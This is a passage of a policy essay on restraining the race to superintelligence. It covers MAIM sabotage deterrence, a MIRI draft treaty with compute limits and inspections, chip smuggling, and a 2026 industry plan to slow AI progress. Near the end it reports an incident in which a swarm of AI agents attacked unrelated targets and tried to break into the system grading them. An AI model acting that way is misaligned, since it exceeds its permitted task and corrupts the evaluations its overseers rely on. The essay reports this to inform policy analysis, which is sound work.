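The threat of sabotage also has to remain credible when the other side threatens to retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might therefore prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence. They also point out that most people regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so a government would struggle to justify an attack to its own citizens and allies.

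Hendrycks and Khoja expect those attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They add that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state would sabotage a project before it was finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The damage would remain even if it was unclear who was responsible.

This difference gives MAIM one advantage over nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody, but sabotaging an unfinished AI project might still prevent the harm, so a state has a reason to carry out its threat even after the threat has failed to deter.

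The Iranian precedent is less encouraging than it seemed in September 2025, because the bombing left the enriched uranium unaccounted for. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. The United States decided against striking China even in 1964, before China had tested a bomb.

### When losing the project is not enough

The sixth condition, that the threat must outweigh the gain, is harder to meet here than in most disputes. The view that motivates MAIM is that the winner of the race might dominate the world permanently, and the loser might be conquered or destroyed. Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay could outweigh those stakes.

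Rehman and colleagues put the objection more sharply. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it may as well defy the threat and hope that the sabotage fails. It is in the same position as the developer in the first section who loses nothing by failing.

The two losses aren't quite equal, though. A country that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can go on running its existing models, whereas a country that defies the threat may lose the buildings and everything it has spent. But if sabotage only causes a delay, the threat may still fail to deter. Suppose that the developer who is indifferent to extinction expects an undisturbed project to be worth 70, as before. Each attack costs 20 in repairs and, by causing delay, takes a fifth off the remaining value of success. After one attack, the project is still worth 36, so the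 developer goes ahead even if the attack is certain. After two, it is worth about 5, so the developer would give up only if it expected a third. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single demonstration of force might achieve little, and why the deterrer would have to convince its target that it was ready to keep attacking.

The other way to increase the potential losses is to threaten things besides the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably require this, through threats of wider hostilities or attacks on ordinary industry. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which theorists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate.

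Hendrycks and Khoja answer by imagining a rival that pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. If sabotage is most likely when the rival uses the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the rival may choose safer ones. It will also have to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it refuses every offer to negotiate while the pressure rises, other states will at least know what they are facing and can consider "sober next steps". The first two effects would be valuable even if deterrence failed. The third is less comforting, because those steps might amount to war if the rival is a heavily defended nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a real state would let things go so far.

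States usually meet the last of the seven conditions, which requires only that they take costs and benefits into account. Abecassis worries more about how they would weigh them. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, how much power it will confer or how well sabotage would work. One government might respond with caution, while another might assume the worst about its rival and gamble. Leaders under pressure at home, or convinced that a crisis is coming, may take risks that look irrational from abroad. MAIM's main difficulty with states is therefore that a government could weigh the costs and benefits carefully and still decide that the power AI might bring, or the fear of losing out on it, justifies the risk.

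### The four kinds of developer

MAIM can restrain some developers who are unmoved by warnings about extinction, because it does not depend on shared fear. Someone who welcomes humanity's replacement by AI still loses his project if rivals wreck it. Harris's developer, who wants his own logo on the successor, would lose his chance of building it. A successionist who doesn't mind who builds the successor, or when, is harder to deter because he loses nothing from a delay. With the numbers above, it would take four attacks to make his project not worth pursuing.

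Under MAIM, a developer who does not weigh consequences will ignore the threat of sabotage, but the sabotage itself might still stop them, at least for a time, by taking away the means to continue. Mutual assured destruction has no such fallback, because retaliation comes after the missiles have been launched and so cannot stop an attacker who is indifferent to the threat.

Threatening the anxious racer, who dreads losing even more than the catastrophe, achieves little. MAIM helps more by threatening the racer's rival. In the first section's example, the racer valued proceeding at −130 and losing at −200. If it believes it has more than a 35 per cent chance of stopping the rival by sabotage, holding back becomes the better choice, even if nobody threatens the racer itself. Each side's ability to wreck the other's project could therefore free both from Tan's "suicide region", where each races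 because it is sure the other will. But a racer that doubts its own saboteurs will probably keep a project going as insurance.

A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction may still fear for its data centres, so a threat against them could work, but only if the government learns that its rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that MAIM works only if the main participants already believe in it, and they repeat a warning from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A disbelieving government might also fail to threaten anyone, since it would see no reason to fear a rival's project. MAIM can restrain a target that does not fear the catastrophe, but it needs at least one capable state that fears either the catastrophe or domination by a rival.

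### When the target is a company

Companies build the most advanced AI, but MAIM directs most of its threats at governments. If an American founder is willing to accept extinction, a threat from Beijing restrains that founder only if Washington passes it on. If Washington instead guarded the data centres and paid for repairs, for fear of falling behind China, the founder would be less likely to fail and would lose less by failing. Even a government that fears extinction could therefore remove the consequences that would have deterred the founder.

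Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company's AI project and a government's. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, according to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). A country could therefore be attacked over a company project that its government had neither ordered nor understood.

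That danger also gives governments a reason to supervise their own companies, which may be the most useful thing MAIM could achieve. The scheme requires a government that can be deterred and that has enough power at home to withhold permission, chips or electricity from founders who can't be. If the government fails to act, foreign saboteurs can still attack a data centre, but they cannot recall a finished model once the company has published its weights.

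### Staying vulnerable or digging in

Mazarr disputes the premise that superintelligence would arrive suddenly enough to tempt anyone into a preventive attack. He expects it to come in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would take time to build. In early 2026 he saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing expected a sudden, decisive advantage. If he is right, neither side will face a moment when it must attack or submit, and MAIM would create a permanent threat of war unnecessarily.

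He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to absorb an attack and strike back, which made attacking first pointless. Mazarr therefore wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack anyone else's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes discouraging war by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend nearly the opposite, because they think vulnerability restrains every side.

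The choice between the two depends partly on who is building the AI. Well-protected data centres should reassure developers if they all dread the catastrophe and mainly fear one another, but would make a developer who is indifferent to extinction harder to stop. One could reasonably prefer Mazarr's approach while AI progress remains gradual, but worry about having adopted it if a recursion began.

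Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to any race for superintelligence, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if MAIM had never been proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think both deterrence and an unrestrained race would increase the risk of nuclear war, but cannot say which would increase it more.

### Reassurance, the other half of the threat

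Schelling considered the promise to leave a compliant adversary alone as necessary to deterrence as the threat. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could make that promise about AI. Their "restraint" is narrower than the mutual restraint discussed so far. The United States would still build very powerful AI, but would convince its adversaries that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival, so they would have less reason to attack first.

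Such a promise is hard to make believable, because it concerns what the country will do once it no longer has to care what others think. Patell and Guest write that AI might make the country so powerful that penalties which matter today would become trivial, and that the country's intentions might change with a new president or the temptations of power. Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not reveal a government's intentions. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 1,000 and would lose 100 in a preventive war. If giving up 50 as a show of goodwill would avert the war, the aggressive government would do it, just as a peaceful one would. A penalty imposed only for breaking the promise could deter the aggressive government, but here it would have to be at least 1,000.

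Ordinary promises do not carry penalties that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, and other countries could hardly punish a United States that had overpowered them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. Congress could take more control over decisions to attack, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today.

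Reassurance need not be complete, however, because an adversary will usually be unsure that it is in danger. Suppose it thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting a preventive war, and so attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can make one country dominant, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be that country, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse its power. The product is 15 per cent, so it attacks. If reassurance lowers its estimate of the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the product falls to 9 per cent and it waits.

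That calculation leaves out the risk that the United States would lose control of its AI. If the adversary puts that risk at another 5 per cent and considers it as bad as domination, the total risk rises to 14 per cent and the adversary attacks after all, even though it has come to trust American intentions. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to show that its AI was safe or stop building it.

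## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and those who would not join

Researchers at MIRI want the United States to stop pursuing superintelligence, provided that China and everyone else stop too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards it until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They admit that no government is ready to sign the treaty. Under MAIM, states would sabotage dangerous projects as they found them, while the treaty would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection before anyone had cheated.

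### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty limits the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because these are easier to measure than a new model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict. Article IV would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it was using only methods from an approved list. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

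Article V would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move their chips to a registered facility within 120 days. However, the researchers expect the search for the smallest clusters to take up to two years. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep running existing models. Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor them with cameras and power measurements, and would rerun some of the work the owners had declared. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

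Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility, and countries outside the treaty would normally receive no new chips. Articles VIII and IX would restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each government would punish violators at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

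The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. Under Article X, a country that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would allow any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips involved, whether or not that country had signed. The other members promise not to retaliate. Article XV would let a member leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XII would still apply to it.

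### Where the treaty relies on fear

| Part of the treaty | Whom it restrains | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Joining and staying (Articles I, III, XV) | Governments | Fear of the catastrophe, or of what a rival might build |
| Training limits (IV) | Companies | Fear of penalties, backed by control of the chips |
| Registering and monitoring chips (V, VII) | Owners of large clusters | Denial of means, if their government cooperates |
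| No chips for outsiders (VI) | Non-members | Denial of means |
| Research limits (VIII, IX) | Researchers | Fear of penalties |
| Protection for whistleblowers (X) | Secret projects | Their own staff's fear of the catastrophe |
| Sanctions and the threat of force (XII) | Violators and non-members | Fear of penalties |
| Use of force (XII) | Violators and non-members | Denial of means |

The treaty can work without changing the mind of a founder who would accept human extinction. If his government signs it, he must obey the law or lose his chips. Under Article II, members assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so no one has to prove the founder's intent. Employees could also help stop an employer who is not afraid. Scher and colleagues expect some employees of secret projects to report them out of fear for their own lives, and Article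 X offers these employees asylum.

Article VI can keep chips from a country that has none, but not from the two governments in charge, since nobody can keep them from the United States and China already has many. Each government would give up its freedom to use the chips it controls only if it feared the catastrophe or what the other would build. If either were indifferent to extinction and confident of winning the race, nothing in the treaty would induce it to join.

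### Proving that nobody is cheating

Even two frightened governments would each need evidence that the other had stopped. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson from the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

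The MIRI draft's figure of 20 inspections a year is also a guess, as Scher and colleagues say of most of their numbers. If a secret data centre were in one of 100 suspicious buildings, and inspectors chose 20 of them at random, the data centre would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping inspection that year. Good intelligence would make inspectors much more likely to find it. Scher and colleagues think spy agencies can probably find any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s from its size, heat and power supply, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

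The veto is a bigger weakness than the limit of 20. Because the council must approve each challenge inspection unanimously, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, whose work the treaty protects, and might treat the veto as an admission of guilt.

Even governments that were complying would have reasons to refuse inspectors access. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to reassure an adversary can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. Limiting access protects those secrets but leaves the adversary less sure that the government is complying. Daley adds that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI tools, for example, would help inspectors detect cheating but also help them work out secrets from the same records,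 so governments might agree to share less. Article VII allows less physical access to the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies to make the treaty acceptable to them, but a government would probably hide a forbidden project in those data centres.

Daley considers a milder agreement, in which the two countries would warn each other of large training runs but could continue developing AI. Even then, a country that expected a short lead to become a permanent monopoly would not join, because it would want to keep its work secret if it were ahead. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," Daley writes, though inspections may still reveal in time that a rival is indifferent to the risk.

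The record of arms control gives some reason for pessimism. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight and that verified agreements have been declining for thirty years. New START, one of the nuclear treaties on which Scher and colleagues modelled their draft, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026).

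The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The MIRI draft partly avoids this objection because it counts chips and factories. But the same chip can run a chatbot or help train a dangerous model, so inspectors must also find out what people are using the chips for.

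### Countries that refuse

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues for enforcing a halt. It first argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join the ban because they and their children would die too. It adds that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them.

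On this view, people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The supplement concedes that some government might take that gamble. With the values from the first worked example, 100 for success and −1,000 for catastrophe, the gamble has an expected value of 45. If catastrophe is almost certain, the expected value falls to nearly −1,000. This part of the argument therefore depends on persuading leaders that the danger is overwhelming.

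A leader who remained unpersuaded that AI was dangerous would still have reason to fear a coalition of major powers that had announced they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. If he went ahead anyway, the coalition could use military force as a last resort, and the supplement accepts that this might lead to war.

It cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, though that precedent looks weaker after the war of 2026. Scher and colleagues also cite the strikes, but say a precedent shows only that governments can take a measure, not that it will work. A large data centre should be easier to find and destroy than uranium in a tunnel, but a copy of a finished model would be far easier to hide than either.

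Article XII is meant to leave a violator a tolerable way out. It rules out regime change and annexation, and it requires attackers to state publicly what would make them stop.

The plan needs governments that fear superintelligence enough to enforce it. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, Vice President JD Vance said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A government with that attitude is unlikely to bomb a foreign data centre to prevent human extinction.

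Enforcers would also need to restrain themselves. Article XII lets a member attack on its own evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council's decisions generally need unanimity, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The treaty forbids using AI as a pretext for other aims, but a powerful member would in effect judge its own case. Article II would make a pretext easier to find, because it presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

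A violator with nuclear weapons might deter the enforcers from striking. Suppose a government thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, and that an air strike has an even chance of stopping a dangerous project. If it believes the project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points and be worth up to a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war. If it puts the danger at 1 per cent, the strike would be worth only a 5 per cent chance. The threat to strike is therefore only as credible as the enforcers' fear of extinction. A nuclear-armed leader who thinks the danger is nonsense may assume that nobody in Washington or Beijing believes in it either, and dismiss the threat as a bluff.

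That mistake could start a war that neither side wanted. The supplement accepts the risk of miscalculation and urges the coalition to make its intentions as clear as possible. Training could also outpace the complaint process. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, but 100,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they considered dangerous in 2025, so crossing it would not in itself be a disaster. But a government that discovered a far larger run under way might not wait five days for an explanation.

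### How long chip controls could hold

For now, chip controls would have few places to cover. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. China's own factories could not easily replace imported chips, since Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the 18 per cent outside the two countries equals roughly 4 million H100 chips, so the two governments could not enforce a halt without help from others.

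Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. These trends reduce the number of organisations that can build the most advanced model. But someone defying a halt would need only a dangerous model, not the most advanced one, and reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year.

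Chips are one reason, since a dollar spent on them buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. Better training methods matter more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of filtering the training data, which lets a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, which put the factor at about three or four.

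A month after the draft treaty appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave much higher figures. Based on models released from 2023 to 2025, it estimated gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used far more computing than they needed.

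The difference matters a great deal for the treaty. An unregistered cluster of 16 chips can do 10²² FLOP of training in a week, so the controls would fail once 10²² FLOP was enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The table shows when this would happen if nobody restricted research, and how far the cost of a $1 billion project would fall when cheaper chips are also counted.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ | Cost of the $1 billion project after two years |
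|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years 2 months | $50 million |
| 20-fold | 18 months | $1.1 million |
| 60-fold | 13 months | $125,000 |

Many companies and almost any government could afford the project at $50 million, and many individuals could afford it at $125,000. If the 20-fold estimate is right, a treaty that began a year late would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²² FLOP to forbid the same models.

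The research limits in Article VIII are meant to prevent this, so the chip controls would work only as long as those limits held. The limits rely mainly on penalties, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting attention. A researcher whom penalties did not deter could therefore gradually undo the controls meant for such people. If progress continued, even home computers would eventually be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

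Smuggling weakens the controls more directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China despite American export controls, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. The cases that reach court can be large, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports on one arrest.

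So far, smuggling has mostly given more chips to a country that already had many, and has probably added few new developers. The treaty would also remove one cause of smuggling, which is that reselling these chips is legal in China today. As a member, China would have to stop the trade and register the chips. However, a secret project elsewhere would need far fewer chips than have been smuggled into China. With 10,000 H100s, 1.5 per cent of that estimated total, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The inspectors' task would get easier over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years and smugglers would struggle to replace them if the factories stayed under control.

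Models that anyone can download put the largest number of people beyond the reach of chip controls. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, so they try only to prevent large modifications, by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. But 16 chips, too few to require registration, could reach that limit in about 73 days. Anyone with $500,000 could therefore break the rule, and only the fear of punishment would deter them.

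How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough that running them would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to assume now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. If published models could do serious AI research, inspectors would have to check what people were asking them to do, which would be far more intrusive than checking whether a data centre was training a new model.

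### A treaty that takes effect later

Under the MIRI draft, governments would give up frontier AI now because of a danger that many of them doubt. After the 2024 American election, a writer from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a less demanding "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Members' public AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. A company could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a standard borrowed from nuclear reactors.

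A government that does not believe in the danger could sign this treaty and give up almost nothing, since it would expect the halt never to come. That is an advantage over the MIRI draft, but the treaty postpones the hardest decision until late in the race, when, as Tan warns, a country that had fallen behind might rush. By then there would also be more chips in more places. Because there is no reliable way to predict what a model will be able to do, the institutes might also order the halt too late.

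A developer who would accept extinction could support the conditional treaty for years and then ignore it. To stop him, governments would need to have registered the chips while they still thought the danger was remote. The MIRI draft's plan for building up to a full treaty begins with measures such as tracking chips and sharing the locations of data centres.

### Punishment by the AI itself

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes adding a declaration to any such agreement. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks a widely supported agreement on AI should lose more than they gain by it. The penalty would come from the superintelligence that the violator had built, which would probably learn of the declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward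 its makers for breaking the agreement, or might punish them. A developer who foresaw this would have less reason to cheat.

The proposal needs no inspectors, and it targets the prize that makes racing attractive. But taking away slightly more than the violator gained is enough to deter only if punishment is certain. A developer may well doubt that a kind and wise AI would see any point in punishing a violation it could no longer prevent.

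Manheim concedes that the AI might not care about broken agreements, for instance because it obeys only its makers. He thinks such an AI would be so untrustworthy that building it would be self-defeating, and he hopes most developers would see this. But a developer confident of controlling his AI would not see it, and he has the most to gain by cheating.

This measure requires more of the person it is meant to restrain than any other discussed here. He must believe that superintelligence is possible, that the one he builds will be fair-minded, and that its opinion of him will affect something he values. A successionist like Faggella might believe all three, since he wants a worthy successor and might hate to have it condemn him. But the measure does not fit a developer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, or one who expects to die with everyone else and does not mind.

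## The 2026 plan of leading AI companies to slow down together

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies said publicly that their industry should improve its models more slowly. No government had ordered them to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed what he calls pacing, in which companies continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His plan starts with volunteers, whereas the MIRI treaty would restrain companies through governments and control of chips. A company that does not mind the danger, or does not believe in it, can therefore decline to join Amodei's plan.

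### Three endorsements in nine hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now called SpaceXAI, quoted the essay and added "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through. Musk's support surprised people most, because he had said a year earlier that he had more or less accepted that AI might turn out badly.

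Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

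A developer who is indifferent to human extinction could still slow down for fear of a wrecked internet, which would be bad for business. The plan therefore does not rest entirely on a shared fear of extinction.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

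### What companies would have to do

In the first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine models both during and after training. A company could accept the evaluators and still train at full speed. But if it later promised to slow down, its rivals could ask the evaluators whether it had.

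The second step, which is much more demanding, is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei says some kinds of coordination need help from government. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of what OpenAI does alone, but a joint speed limit may need such legal protection.

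In the third step, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. However, the speed of research is harder to measure than the number of missiles, which is why the MIRI draft relies on counting chips.

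### Spending the lead over China

According to Amodei, American companies can slow down in the first two steps only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. If they slow down more, he writes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead without having taken the same care.

If China doesn't slow down, American companies can gain only as much time as their lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is eight months. If American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead lasts 16 months. At three-quarters speed it lasts 32 months. Either way, by the time the lead is gone, the Americans are eight months behind where they would have been, so they have gained only eight months for safety work. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they need a lead that long, or China has to slow down too.

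Export controls can slow China without its consent. Amodei wants to keep them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills in Congress that he supports to that end, including one on chip security. This part of the plan denies Chinese developers the means to advance as quickly, so it would work whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the lead can ever be long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause infeasible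 and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Nobody has defined the lead, either. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks whether it means a lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robots or factories, since different countries could be ahead in each. Without a definition, any company that would rather not slow down can say that the lead has become too short. Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He adds that a very large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and provoke the kind of attack that MAIM's advocates expect. Using the lead for safety work might calm Beijing a little, but tightening export controls to lengthen it probably would not.

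Amodei's limit assumes that China will not pace itself, and in September Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of heart there. The governments have had some contact, and in a footnote to his second essay Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help each government learn whether the other is frightened, though it would not slow anyone down.

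### The company that carries on

The same reasoning applies inside the United States, where the gaps are shorter. If one American company is two months behind the leaders and refuses to slow down, the others can slow down by only two months before it catches up. They would then have to give up pacing or let the least careful company lead. So the plan works only if every American company near the front is willing to slow down, or if something restrains those that are not.

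For the period before any law, Amodei proposes what he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the policy. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

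This could influence a founder who does not fear extinction but does want good engineers. But the pressure is mild, and it weakens if the people who care most about safety all avoid the same company, leaving it with staff who don't mind. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that the method works best for whichever company is ahead, as Amodei admits. Anthropic therefore has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, and its rivals race to keep up.

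David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, proposed a simpler test on the night of 12 September. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the plan was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. This is a fair test of sincerity, because a slowdown that required a sacrifice would, like Castro's letter, be better evidence than a statement. But it is a poor test of whether pacing would work, and a company that races because it fears its rivals might fail it even if it meant everything it said.

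Trump did not want to slow AI companies down, and ABC News listed his pushback among the obstacles to the plan. On 29 September he promised not to "stifle" the technology and brought industry leaders to the White House to sign an accord on what he now calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta had not been among the four companies that backed pacing on 12 September, so the accord brought in one possible holdout.

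The accord did so by asking less of the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of checks. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the first two as internal controls on what models can do and an internal team to make sure the controls work. The other two are outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

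The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company could keep that promise while still racing, so it does not amount to mutual restraint. The promise also does not cover companies that did not sign, including any founded later. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility and credited Trump. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

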